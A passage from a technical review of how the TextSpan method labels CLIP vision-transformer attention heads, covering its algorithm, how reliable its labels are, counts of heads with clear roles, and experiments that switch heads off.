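3. Choose the text with the highest variance.
4. Subtract from every output, and from every text, the part that lies along the chosen text.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

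The subtraction keeps the algorithm from choosing the same direction twice. Without it, a head that varied strongly with redness might get "red", "a red object" and "an image with a red color" as its top three texts.

Because variance doesn't depend on sign, TextSpan can choose "red" for a head whose output moves toward the "red" vector for some images or away from it for others. The label therefore identifies a direction along which the output varies, but doesn't establish that the head detects red things.

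### A worked example

Suppose the joint space has only two dimensions and a head's outputs for three images are (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2), which average to zero. The list has three texts, "red", "red scarf" and "dog", whose vectors all have length 1.

| Text | Vector | Dot products | Variance | Vector after removing "red" | Dot products | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 3, −3, 0 | 6 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
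| red scarf | (0.8, 0.6) | 3, −1.8, −1.2 | 4.56 | (0, 0.6) | 0.6, 0.6, −1.2 | 0.72 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 2 |

In the first round, "red" has the highest variance, so TextSpan chooses it and removes the first coordinate from everything. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −2). The rest of "red scarf" points in the same direction as "dog" but is 0.6 times as long. Variance grows with the square of length, so "red scarf" scores 0.36 times as much as "dog", and TextSpan chooses "dog".

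By the team's measure $V$, the two texts are equally good second choices. The outputs have a total variance of 8, of which "red" explains 6. Either "dog" or "red scarf" explains the remaining 2, because each together with "red" spans the whole plane. Dividing each variance by the squared length of what is left of the text would reveal the tie, since 0.72/0.36 is also 2. The published version of TextSpan doesn't include this step.

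The length of a vector can therefore change a head's label even when the head's outputs stay the same. Someone who saw "red" and "dog" would probably conclude that the head mixes color with animals, while "red" and "red scarf" would suggest a head for red things.

This effect makes TextSpan less likely to choose texts that resemble ones already chosen, because those texts lose the most length. It should make TextSpan's lists more varied and a head's role harder to recognize, so it is unlikely to explain why the shape head's top five texts are so alike.

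Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) showed in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that TextSpan closely matches simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. The older algorithm never shortens the text vectors. It doesn't have to, because the outputs have no component left along the directions already chosen. In the example, the remaining output (0, 1) has a dot product of 0.6 with both the full and the shortened "red scarf" vectors.

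The older algorithm also sums the absolute values of the dot products instead of taking their variance. In the example, "red" and "red scarf" would then tie at 6 in the first round, and "dog" would score 4. Even a head's first label can therefore depend on how the algorithm scores the texts.

### How well do the texts reproduce the heads?

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the chosen texts capture what the heads contribute. They replaced the contribution of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto the head's own texts, and replaced all MLP terms and earlier attention terms with their averages. With 60 texts per head, ViT-L classified 72.77 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.25 percent for the intact model. Averaging only the MLP terms reduced accuracy to 74.12 percent, so the projection probably accounts for at most about 1.4 points of the drop.

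Describing a head's contribution with 60 directions simplifies it only slightly, even though the contribution has 768 numbers. The 16 heads in each ViT-L layer share a width of 1,024, so each head computes only 64 numbers per token. Apart from small terms from biases and normalization, everything a head can contribute therefore lies in a 64-dimensional part of the joint space. TextSpan first projects the texts into that part, where 60 independent directions leave only four dimensions uncovered. Even 60 directions chosen at random there would capture 60/64, or 94 percent, of the variance on average.

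Results with fewer texts are more informative, because 10 random directions would capture only 16 percent on average. The team tested sets of 10 to 60 texts and compared their own 3,498 sentences with the 3,498 most common English words and with 3,498 random vectors. Their sentences gave higher accuracy than either alternative at every size, so they fit the heads better than arbitrary directions do.

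Some of that advantage may arise because CLIP classifies images by comparing them with sentences, and directions taken from other sentences probably preserve the information used in that comparison. Random directions that explained the same amount of variance might still lose more of this information.

Accuracy also cannot confirm that any particular text is right, because it depends only on the space that the texts span together. In the worked example, the pair "red" and "dog" reproduces the outputs perfectly, and so does the pair "red" and "red scarf".

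The projection in TextSpan's first step adds to this uncertainty. On average, a random vector in the joint space has only one twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace. Sentences that suit a head will have more, but the projection discards the rest. Two texts with quite different meanings could therefore look alike after projection.

Gentile and colleagues tried to rebuild directions in the heads' outputs from whole text vectors, without this projection. They couldn't reproduce every direction fully, even with 50 concepts for each, chosen from more than a million. They suspect some directions contain information that doesn't match any concept people would recognize.

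Gandelsman and colleagues checked individual texts more directly by finding the images whose contribution from a head was most similar to one of the head's texts. For three randomly chosen heads with ten texts each, the images matched the text in most cases. They also mapped which patches contribute to a text through a particular head. For one head in the second-to-last layer and the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", these were the patches that showed the Eiffel Tower. These checks support a text as a description of what the head's output varies with, but another text might fit just as well.

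### How the list of texts affects the labels

TextSpan can only choose texts from its list. To make the list, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general characteristics that could describe almost any image. The prompt included six sample phrases, including one about texture and one about cold green tones. After ChatGPT wrote a first set of sentences, the team asked it for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colors and letters. The final list had 3,498 sentences.

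Adding these sentences can make a head's role easier to notice. If the list had only one sentence about letters, a head for letters could have only one such label. But the additions also make heads more likely to look specialized in the properties the team already suspected. For example, if a head's output varies with both color and weather, and the list has a hundred sentences about color but only three about weather, color is likely to dominate the head's top five texts.

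Chance is unlikely to produce such lists. Even if a tenth of the sentences were about color, five drawn at random would all be about color only once in 100,000 draws. The more realistic risk is that the choice of candidate sentences determines which of a head's several properties we see. To avoid this, researchers could fix the candidate sentences before looking at any head.

The team also tried a second list of 28,767 sentences, in which ChatGPT described typical images of each ImageNet category without naming the category. This list gave higher accuracy than the first when there were few texts per head, but roughly the same accuracy with 60. Sentences based on ImageNet categories can be expected to help classify ImageNet images, and similar accuracy doesn't mean that the heads would keep the same roles.

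Later researchers used other lists. For CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) used the 30,000 most common English words. Gentile and colleagues compared four lists: TextSpan's 3,498 sentences, 15,000 frequent words and word pairs from image captions, 153,000 entries from the dictionary WordNet, and 1.35 million concepts from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. With every method they tried, ConceptNet gave the closest reconstruction of the heads' output directions. A longer list nearly always contains something closer to a given direction, so this doesn't prove that ConceptNet's labels are more accurate.

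The comparison did reveal gaps in TextSpan's sentences. They mostly describe whole scenes, so they often miss narrower properties. They also leave out sexual and violent content, so TextSpan could not give a head such a label even if the head specialized in it. Gentile and colleagues found output directions in CLIP's heads that represent nudity and violence.

The same study can be used to check some of the roles, because it describes heads without using Gandelsman and colleagues' sentences or measuring outputs on images. Gentile and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, the method Voss and colleagues had used on InceptionV1's early layers, to each head's matrix $W^{l,h}$. This gives up to 64 directions in which a head can change the class token, and they described each direction with five ConceptNet concepts.

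In three of their examples, the concepts agree well with the texts that TextSpan had chosen for the same head:

| Head (layers and heads numbered from 0) | Some of TextSpan's texts for the head | Some ConceptNet concepts for one of its directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 4 | a pair of subjects, five subjects, a trio of friends | two girls, two combatants, comedy duos |
| Layer 21, head 11 | the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro | San Diego, Catalina Island, Southern California |
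| Layer 22, head 7 | winter wonderland, springtime blooms, autumn leaves | late December, winter wear, barren trees in winter |

This agreement makes it less likely that the roles merely reflect the sentence list. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because both methods use CLIP's text encoder and the examples were chosen for illustration. Gentile and colleagues' method also scores concepts higher if they resemble those already selected, so the similarity among a direction's five concepts is partly a result of the scoring.

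The choice of images could bias TextSpan too. If few of the images contained writing, a head for letters would show little variation related to letters. This seems to be a smaller problem in practice. Basile and colleagues compared each head's main directions of variation across image datasets and found that the roles of specialized heads remained stable.

### From descriptions to a role

TextSpan links a head to text descriptions but doesn't assign them a concept such as "shape" or "color", as *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions and named the roles themselves. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024), researchers labeled five heads by hand, then gave these to ChatGPT as examples and had it name the property shared by each remaining head's descriptions. In both cases, a person or a model has to judge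 whether a head's five descriptions have enough in common to count as one role.

The top five texts also cover only part of what a head does. Basile and colleagues found that in late layers, the direction in which a head's output varies most explains only about 10 percent of the variance. No other direction can explain more, so any five together explain at most about half on average. A head whose top five texts all describe shapes may vary in many other ways that the label doesn't cover.

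TextSpan's texts reflect even the strongest direction better for some heads than for others. Basile and colleagues selected five texts to fit that direction alone and compared them with TextSpan's five. For a head labeled "letters", the two sets were very similar, almost five standard deviations closer than TextSpan's texts are to the list as a whole. For other heads, the sets had little in common, which suggests that those heads' roles depend on several directions.

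For this reason, Gentile and colleagues argue that one description per head is too coarse. They ran TextSpan with its original sentences and separately with ConceptNet, and had a language model rate how well each explanation matched the images most similar to it. Their own explanations, one for each direction, matched better than TextSpan's with either list. However, the rating favors narrow explanations. For example, a picture of a mint-green wall matches "green" more closely than it matches a list of five colors, even if the head as a whole handles color.

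TextSpan's more serious limitation for comparing heads with branches is that it describes one head at a time and doesn't measure how a property is distributed across all of them. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) used a related method that could fill this gap. In models that generate text, it measured what fraction of each head's variance could be explained by a list of words for one concept, such as the names of countries. This gives every head a score for the same concept, which shows whether the concept is concentrated in a few heads or spread over many.

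For CLIP, the method would need short word lists or few steps. Basile and colleagues typically let the algorithm choose 50 words, but in a 64-dimensional head, 50 random directions would already explain 78 percent of the variance on average.

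## How many CLIP heads have one clear role?

Between a third and a little over half of the 64 heads that Gandelsman and colleagues labeled have one clear role, depending on how strict the standard is. Several of the clearest roles, especially color and geographic location, belong to more than one head.

The paper's appendix lists the top five descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L (layers 20 to 23). Layers and heads are both numbered from 0, so L22.H1, the shape head, is head 1 of layer 22. The main text shows nine selected heads with names such as "Counting" and "Letters", none of them from layer 20. Many of the lists in the appendix point less clearly to a single role.

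### The heads with the clearest roles

These are five of the clearest cases, with the descriptions shortened:

| Head | Role | Top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H1 | Shapes | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, rectangular object, sphere |
| L22.H11 | Colors | charcoal gray, sepia, white backdrop, high-contrast black and white, red |
| L23.H10 | Counting | six subjects, four people, the number 3, the number 10, the number fifteen |
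| L21.H11 | Geographic location | Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul |
| L22.H8 | Letters | the letters V, F, D, T and X |

Even some of these names are debatable. L23.H10 has two descriptions about how many people there are and three about numbers, which might mean printed numerals. Counting people and reading numerals are different abilities, and we can't tell from the five texts which one the head contributes to. Only one of L22.H11's descriptions mentions a bright color, so "tone" might suit it better than "color".

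Gandelsman and colleagues also checked some roles without using text. For a given head, they compared two images $I$ and $I'$ by the dot product of the head's contributions to them,

$$\langle c^{l,h}(I),\, c^{l,h}(I')\rangle,$$

and looked for the images with the highest values. In one example, a color head returned images with black-and-white objects, while a counting head returned images with two objects for the same starting picture. This supports counting over reading numerals, although the team chose the examples for illustration.

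Counting the clear roles requires a list of properties and a rule for how many descriptions must match. The next table uses the nine properties the team named, plus people, seasons, nature and artistic style, which are easy to see in the other lists.

| Property | All five descriptions match | Four of five match |
|---|---|---|
| Color | L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10, L22.H11, L23.H8 | |
| Named places | L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H13, L23.H6 | |
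| Kinds of scene | L20.H6, L22.H2, L22.H12, L23.H3 | L21.H8 |
| People | L23.H4 | L21.H2, L21.H10 |
| Objects | L22.H3 | L21.H7, L23.H7 |
| Animals | L22.H6 | L23.H2 |
| Textures and patterns | L22.H0 | L23.H12 |
| Numbers | L23.H10 | L20.H4 |
| Shapes | L22.H1 | |
| Letters | L22.H8 | |
| Seasons | | L22.H7 |
| Nature | | L23.H5 |
| Artistic style | | L23.H13 |

All five descriptions match for 20 heads, and at least four match for 31. Of the 20 heads with clear roles, one is in layer 20, four in layer 21, ten in layer 22 and five in layer 23.

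Another reader would sort a few heads differently. The descriptions for L22.H3, which the team called an object head, are of legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table, so it could also be called a clothing head with two exceptions. Merging named places with kinds of scene would give L20.H8 and L21.H13 four matching descriptions each and raise the total from 31 to 33. Such choices don't change the overall finding that about half of the heads have a recognizable role.

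One of the published labels is probably attached to the wrong head. The main text labels L23.H12 as the texture head and lists five descriptions for it, including pointillism, a woven basket design and houndstooth patterns. The appendix lists the same five under L22.H0, and lists polka dots, stripes, a checkered design, pointillism and the Galápagos Islands under L23.H12. The latest version of the paper, from March 2024, still has both lists for L23.H12. The table above follows the appendix because the appendix covers every head. Both heads seem to handle patterns whichever list is right, but anyone who wants to remove "the texture head" should recompute the labels first.

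### Roles that several heads share

For five heads, all of the top five descriptions are about color. These heads have 25 of the roughly 30 color descriptions in the appendix, so color is concentrated in a small group of heads rather than in one head.

The color heads in layers 21 and 22 also seem to specialize in different colors. The descriptions for L21.H9 and L22.H10 are mostly of bright colors, such as blue, purple, yellow and orange, while those for L21.H0 and L22.H11 are mostly of black and white, sepia and gray. This resembles the division between color and black-and-white in AlexNet and InceptionV1. The resemblance is loose because L21.H0 and L22.H11 each have a description for red, and L21.H9 has one for black and white.

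Place names are more scattered. More than 50 of the 320 descriptions name a country, region or city, but only 20 of these belong to the four heads whose top five descriptions are all place names. The rest are spread over nearly 20 other heads.

The remaining properties vary a good deal:

- **Shapes:** All five descriptions of geometric shapes belong to L22.H1.
- **Letters:** Ten descriptions name a letter of the alphabet. Five belong to L22.H8 and the rest to four other heads.
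- **Numbers:** Thirteen descriptions give a number or a count. Five belong to L23.H10, four to L20.H4 and the rest to three other heads.
- **Animals:** The description "An image with dogs" alone is in the top five of six heads.

The letter role has some outside support, since *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* notes that later work also reported late-layer heads that read letters. Heads are also shared outside CLIP's image encoder. In the language part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, Basile and colleagues found that datasets with related content tend to share more of their specialized heads.

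### Comparing these counts with branches

The 5x5 branch of mixed3b contains all 30 curve-related neurons of its layer. The counts of shared roles cover four layers of CLIP heads, and heads in different layers don't work in parallel, so comparing the two doesn't show that the heads are less specialized than the branch.

Within single layers, some properties are as concentrated as the curves are. All five color descriptions in layer 23 belong to L23.H8. If we dealt the layer's 80 descriptions at random to its 16 heads, five each, the probability that all the color descriptions would end up together is

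$$16\Big/\binom{80}{5} \approx 7\times10^{-7},$$

or one in 1.5 million. Allowing for the choice among 13 properties and four layers, it is still only about one in 29,000. In layer 22, the shape descriptions are all in one head and the letter descriptions are all in another. Color, on the other hand, fills two heads in that layer and takes up three of the five descriptions of a third, L22.H14.

Even within a layer, though, the CLIP descriptions are less complete than the InceptionV1 labels. Voss and colleagues had a family label for every neuron in mixed3b, so they could establish that no curve-related neuron was in another branch. The published CLIP lists describe only five directions in each head's 64-dimensional output, so a head could carry a lot of information about color without having a color description in its list. The absence of color from the other lists in layer 23 is therefore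 weak evidence that those heads carry no color information.

The limit of five also makes heads look purer than branches. Suppose we described the curve branch as we describe a head, by drawing five of its 96 neurons at random. The probability that all five would be curve-related is

$$\binom{30}{5}\Big/\binom{96}{5} \approx 0.0023,$$

or about one in 430. Most draws would include boundary, eye or fur detectors, and we would probably call the branch mixed. TextSpan picks directions with high variance instead of drawing at random, so this is only a rough analogy. But it does show that the best-known specialized branch would usually fail the test that 20 of CLIP's heads pass.

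The shape head might in turn fail the test that the branch passes. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much every head in layer 22 varies with shape, including heads whose top descriptions are about something else. They could also apply the heads' test to the branches by computing and labeling the five strongest directions in each branch of mixed3b.

### Heads without a clear role

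By the looser rule, 33 heads have no clear role, and 14 of them are in layer 20. The top descriptions of L20.H5, for example, are Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and a "serendipitous discovery". Those of L20.H14 include a street performer, an antique sculptural element, a celebratory atmosphere, an overwhelmed facial expression and a winter wonderland. Those of L21.H4 include dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls.

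The distribution of place names in layer 20 gives no evidence that some heads specialize in location more than others. Place names make up 21 of the layer's 80 descriptions. Twelve of the 16 heads have at least one, and three heads have three each. If the place names were distributed at random, we would expect 12 or 13 heads to have at least one and about two to have three or more.

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why a head might lack a role. The simplest is that some heads don't correspond to a coherent property. The random-looking place names in layer 20 could come from such a head, or from one whose property is missing from the list of texts.

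Their second explanation is that the list of descriptions has gaps. TextSpan always returns as many descriptions as the user asks for, even if none of them fits well. The top two for L23.H15 are "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance", which are too vague to identify any particular kind of picture. Vague descriptions like these may mean that the list has no good description for the head. The list does lack descriptions of some properties that heads represent, such as nudity and violence. Running TextSpan with a longer list would show how many of the 33 heads gain a role, although a longer list also makes coincidental matches more likely.

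The third explanation is that some heads have a coherent role only in combination. Suppose that $r$ measures how red an image is and $d$ how much it looks like a dog, and that two heads contribute

$$c_1 = r\,u + d\,w, \qquad c_2 = r\,u - d\,w,$$

where $u$ is the direction for red and $w$ the direction for dogs. Each head looks like a mixture of color and animals. Their sum is $2r\,u$, which depends only on color. TextSpan would miss this because it treats heads one at a time. Researchers could look for such cases by applying it to the summed output of several heads, but there are 2,016 pairs among the 64 heads and far more larger groups, so they would need a way to choose candidates.

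The three explanations leave out another possibility. The labels reflect only a head's direct effects, a limitation the team acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. A head in layer 20 can also influence the result through the three later attention layers, and its main function may be to supply them with information. Its direct contribution could then be an incoherent by-product even though the head has a definite role. This would help explain why clear roles are so rare in layer 20. It can't explain the whole pattern, because heads in layer 23 have no later attention layer to supply, yet fewer of them than in layer 22 have five matching descriptions.

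### Scores for six CLIP models

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended the labeling to six models, three trained by OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. The researchers ran TextSpan on every head in the last four layers, had ChatGPT name the roles, and summarized the results in two scores.

The association score is the share of heads for which the researchers judged, by hand, that at least three descriptions match the head's label. The entanglement score is meant to measure how often different heads have the same label, and it is zero when no two heads do. The paper defines it as a "mean frequency" without giving a formula. All six values correspond to whole numbers of heads, such as 22 of 64, so the score is probably the share of heads that have the same label as another head.

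In the model names, B means base size, L means large size, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement score | Association score | Heads with at least three matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 21 of 48 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.52 | 0.145 | 7 of 48 |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.354 | 17 of 48 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 | 8 of 48 |
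| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 29 of 64 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 | 36 of 64 |

The last row shows the model whose 64 heads Gandelsman and colleagues labeled. The researchers conclude that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret, because their heads have more consistent descriptions and share fewer labels. Both scores in the table support this. The researchers also write that OpenAI's large model is more entangled than its two smaller ones, but their own values show that it is less entangled than both.

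The large models score higher on association mostly because of OpenCLIP, where the score rises from about 0.15 at base size to 0.56 at large size. OpenAI's large model scores 0.453 and the better of its two base models scores 0.437, a difference of one head. We can't say how much of the pattern is due to size, because there are only two large models and the base models differ in training data.

The choice of layers may also favor the large models. The last four layers make up a third of a 12-layer base model but only a sixth of a 24-layer large model. In ViT-L, the earliest of these four layers has by far the fewest clear roles. If roles become clear only near the end of a network, the base models would score lower because their last four layers cover a larger share of the network. Comparing the last sixth of each network would remove this difference.

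A model can also have low entanglement because many of its heads have odd labels, rather than because each head has its own clear role. If ChatGPT gives an unusual label to a head with five unrelated descriptions, no other head is likely to share that label, so the head counts as disentangled. To be informative, the score would have to exclude heads that fail the association test, as 28 of the 64 do in the OpenCLIP large model.

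Both scores also depend on how the labels are worded. The paper's examples include heads labeled "location", "environment" and "environment/weather", and counting these as one property rather than three could change the entanglement score considerably. The wording affects the association score because a broad label such as "objects" matches more descriptions than a narrow one such as "clothing". A reader who chooses the best-fitting property for each head can find three matching descriptions for more than 40 heads of the OpenCLIP large model, compared with 36 using ChatGPT's labels.

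The researchers' own software, CLIP-InterpreT, allows for several heads sharing a role. It combines all heads with the same label into one representation, which users can then use to search for images. For a picture of a tiger, a search with the combined color heads of one base model returned images with similar orange, black and green tones. This suggests that heads with the same label have something in common, at least for color.

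With a language model naming the roles, the researchers can apply the same procedure to the 320 heads of six models, and the language model has no stake in finding a particular role. But the five hand-labeled examples in the prompt may bias ChatGPT toward certain kinds of property and toward naming one for every head. The researchers do not report letting ChatGPT answer that a list has no common property, or measuring how often a second labeling gives the same result.

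A simple control would be to mix in lists of five descriptions drawn at random and record how often ChatGPT finds a shared property in them. This control matters most for properties that many of the candidate texts share. If a quarter of the texts named places, about one random list in ten would have three or more place names and could pass the association test as a "location" head. If a tenth of the texts named places, fewer than one list in 100 would. *Pruning the Paradox* later graded heads in a similar way with a Concept Consistency Score, so the same control would be useful there.

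## What happens when labeled heads are switched off?

Switching off labeled heads changes CLIP's behavior roughly as their labels would lead us to expect, at least for heads that handle places and heads that respond to writing. There is much less evidence for other roles. Removing some heads even improves CLIP's results on a task.

### Why a label doesn't show what a head is for

TextSpan's labels describe how a head's output varies from image to image, but CLIP may make little use of that variation. Suppose CLIP has to decide whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. It compares the image representation $M(I)$ with two sentences whose vectors, scaled to length 1, are $t_w$ and $t_l$. It answers "waterbird" if this score is positive:

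$$D(I)=\langle M(I),\,t_w-t_l\rangle.$$

Each head adds the term $\langle c^{l,h}(I),\,t_w-t_l\rangle$ to $M(I)$, so only variation along the direction $t_w-t_l$ affects the answer. A head's output could vary strongly with color without affecting the answer if that variation is at right angles to $t_w-t_l$. Another head's output could vary much less and still determine the answer in many close cases.

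Mean-ablation measures this influence. Replacing the head's contribution with its average changes the score by

$$\langle c^{l,h}_{\mathrm{avg}}-c^{l,h}(I),\,t_w-t_l\rangle,$$

and we can count how many answers change as a result.

If the location label is correct, removing the location heads should mainly affect tasks that involve location, and it should affect them more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers would. A drop in overall accuracy isn't enough to confirm a label.

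The results also depend on how a head is removed. Gandelsman and colleagues measured only direct effects, and the text labels cover only those effects. The later studies change what a head does while the network is running, so they also capture its influence on later layers. A head may therefore be important for reasons its label doesn't cover.

### Location heads and the Waterbirds test

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background, so they often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird, or a landbird on water for a waterbird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

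In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions and marked every head that seemed to handle geographic location or kinds of scene. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of these heads without further training the model. For comparison, they removed 10 random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy, intact | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed |
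|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

Removing the location heads helped more than removing the best of five random sets in every model. This is a stricter test than comparing with the average random set, but five sets give little idea of the possible range, and the paper doesn't specify which layers the random heads came from. If they came from the 64 labeled heads of ViT-L, a set of ten would include one or two location heads on average, which might explain part of the gain from removing random heads.

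The results for each group show more directly how much the models rely on the background:

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

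If a model ignored the background, it would recognize landbirds equally well on land and on water. The intact ViT-L did 47.1 points better on land, and removing the location heads reduced the difference to 22.0 points. The gap between backgrounds shrank for both kinds of bird in all three models, which is good evidence that the removed heads carried background information and that CLIP used it.

Removing the heads also lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water, from 69.8 to 62.3 percent in ViT-H and by 5.6 points in ViT-B. Some loss is expected, because a water background helps a model recognize a waterbird. ViT-H still misclassified more than half of the waterbirds on land. Overall accuracy nevertheless rose by 7 to 11 points in the three models.

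The test treats all location heads as one group. Telling water from land requires recognizing a kind of scene, and it isn't clear that a head for place names such as Alberta and Seoul helps with this. Removing the scene heads and the place-name heads separately would show whether it does. The team also didn't check whether CLIP could still tell colors or shapes apart as well as before.

Image retrieval by single heads is the reverse of ablation, because it keeps one head's contribution and ignores everything else. The color head returned black-and-white objects and the counting head returned pairs of objects, which shows that one head's output can be enough to find images with a given property. This evidence is qualitative, since the team shows example images but doesn't measure how often retrieved images have the right property. It also doesn't establish that CLIP needs the head, because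 other heads may carry the same information.

### Do heads with consistent labels matter more?

Researchers tested in *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) whether heads with consistent descriptions are more important to CLIP than the rest. ChatGPT again chose a label $C_h$ for each head's top five TextSpan descriptions $T_1,\dots,T_5$. Three other language models then judged whether each description fits the label. The Concept Consistency Score counts the descriptions that all three accepted:

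$$\mathrm{CCS}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\left[T_i\text{ fits }C_h\right].$$

Heads with a score of 5 are high-scoring, and those with 0 or 1 are low-scoring. One of the researchers judged 100 descriptions by hand and mostly agreed with the language models (Cohen's kappa was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, 21 of the 64 heads score 5. A similar number, 20, have five descriptions that clearly share one property, but only 15 heads are in both groups. Four of the 21 have the labels "Descriptions", "Descriptive" or "Visual", which would fit almost any sentence. One of these four is L20.H14, whose descriptions have no clear property in common. Neither the counting head L23.H10 nor the color head L22.H11 scores 5. The judges can't correct for vague labels, because they assess only whether the descriptions fit the label.

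To remove heads, the researchers set their attention weights to zero, so that the heads pass nothing on. This table gives the results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 object categories:

| Model | Number of high- and low-scoring heads | Accuracy, intact | Without high-scoring heads | Without low-scoring heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 and 4 | 65.08 | 56.07 | 62.39 |
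| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 and 8 | 54.95 | 53.14 | 53.72 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 and 4 | 68.22 | 51.70 | 65.38 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 13 and 6 | 76.92 | 65.55 | 72.51 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 and 11 | 78.28 | 75.66 | 77.55 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 21 and 3 | 83.37 | 80.07 | 83.25 |

Removing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy more than removing the low-scoring ones in all six models, as it did on a dataset of food photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, removing the low-scoring heads reduced accuracy more in three of the six models. In the LAION-2B version of ViT-B-16, for example, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 82.82 to 78.91 percent without the high-scoring heads and to 75.38 percent without the low-scoring ones.

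The groups also differ in size, most of all in the last model, which has 21 heads in one group and 3 in the other. Dividing each group's accuracy loss by its number of heads narrows the gap considerably, though this is a crude adjustment because the losses from individual heads don't necessarily add up. In the LAION-2B version of ViT-B-16, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by 0.87 points per high-scoring head and 0.74 points per low-scoring head.

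The researchers therefore also removed random sets of the other heads, matched in size, and averaged the results over five draws. The high-scoring heads still mattered more. This is better evidence, but the paper doesn't state whether the random heads came from the same layers. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, nine of the high-scoring heads are in layer 22 and two are in layer 20. If heads near the end of the network matter more for some other reason, the high-scoring heads would look important even if consistency made no difference.

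A more specific test used Country-211, in which the model identifies the country where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's ViT-B-16 was right for 22.81 percent of the photographs. Its accuracy fell to 14.09 percent without the high-scoring location heads and to 10.72 percent without all ten high-scoring heads, so removing the location heads alone caused almost three quarters of the total loss. Few heads were involved, since the published list for this model has one labeled "Locations" and two labeled "Settings". Removing heads with unrelated labels, such as animals, had little effect. Along with the Waterbirds result, this is the best evidence that a text label can predict what a head is used for.

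The results for object heads are weaker. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a ViT-B-32 model fell from 87.6 to 86.02 percent without the object heads, to 87.02 percent without the location heads and to 87.22 percent without the color heads. These differences are small. In both ViT-B-32 models, more high-scoring heads have the label "Objects" than "Colors", so removing the object heads may reduce accuracy more partly because there are more of them.

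### The link with social bias

The same researchers examined whether high-scoring heads contribute to bias. They gave CLIP neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and checked which faces in the FairFace dataset matched best. Their measure, MaxSkew, rises as one race or gender becomes more overrepresented among the best matches.

When the high-scoring heads were switched off, 11 of the 12 values for the six models fell. The exception was the value for race in OpenAI's ViT-L, which rose from 59.28 to 59.75. Many of the reductions were small, but the value for race in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 fell from 64.61 to 55.55.

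That model also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100. A model that matched faces to occupations at random would show hardly any skew, so part of the reduction may reflect general damage. Damage is a less convincing explanation for OpenCLIP's ViT-L, where the value for race fell by 6.3 points while accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 3.3. Measuring bias after removing random heads would help show how much of the reduction comes from general damage, but *Pruning the Paradox* reports bias only for the intact models and for models with their high-scoring heads removed.

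The finding is consistent with the Waterbirds test. A head can carry real information about a property, and CLIP can use that information even when it is misleading or unwanted.

### Heads whose removal improves the results

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started by measuring the effect of removing heads, whereas the studies of location heads labeled heads first and then looked for an effect. They removed each of the 144 heads in turn from the ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a family of CLIP models trained on Chinese captions, and measured how well the model then found the right photograph for a caption. Their measure, mean recall, averages how often the right photograph is among the first 1, 5 and 10 results.

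The method weakens a head rather than switching it off. It multiplies each token's attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if 80 percent of a token's attention was on patches and 20 percent on the class token, the shares become about 29 and 71 percent.

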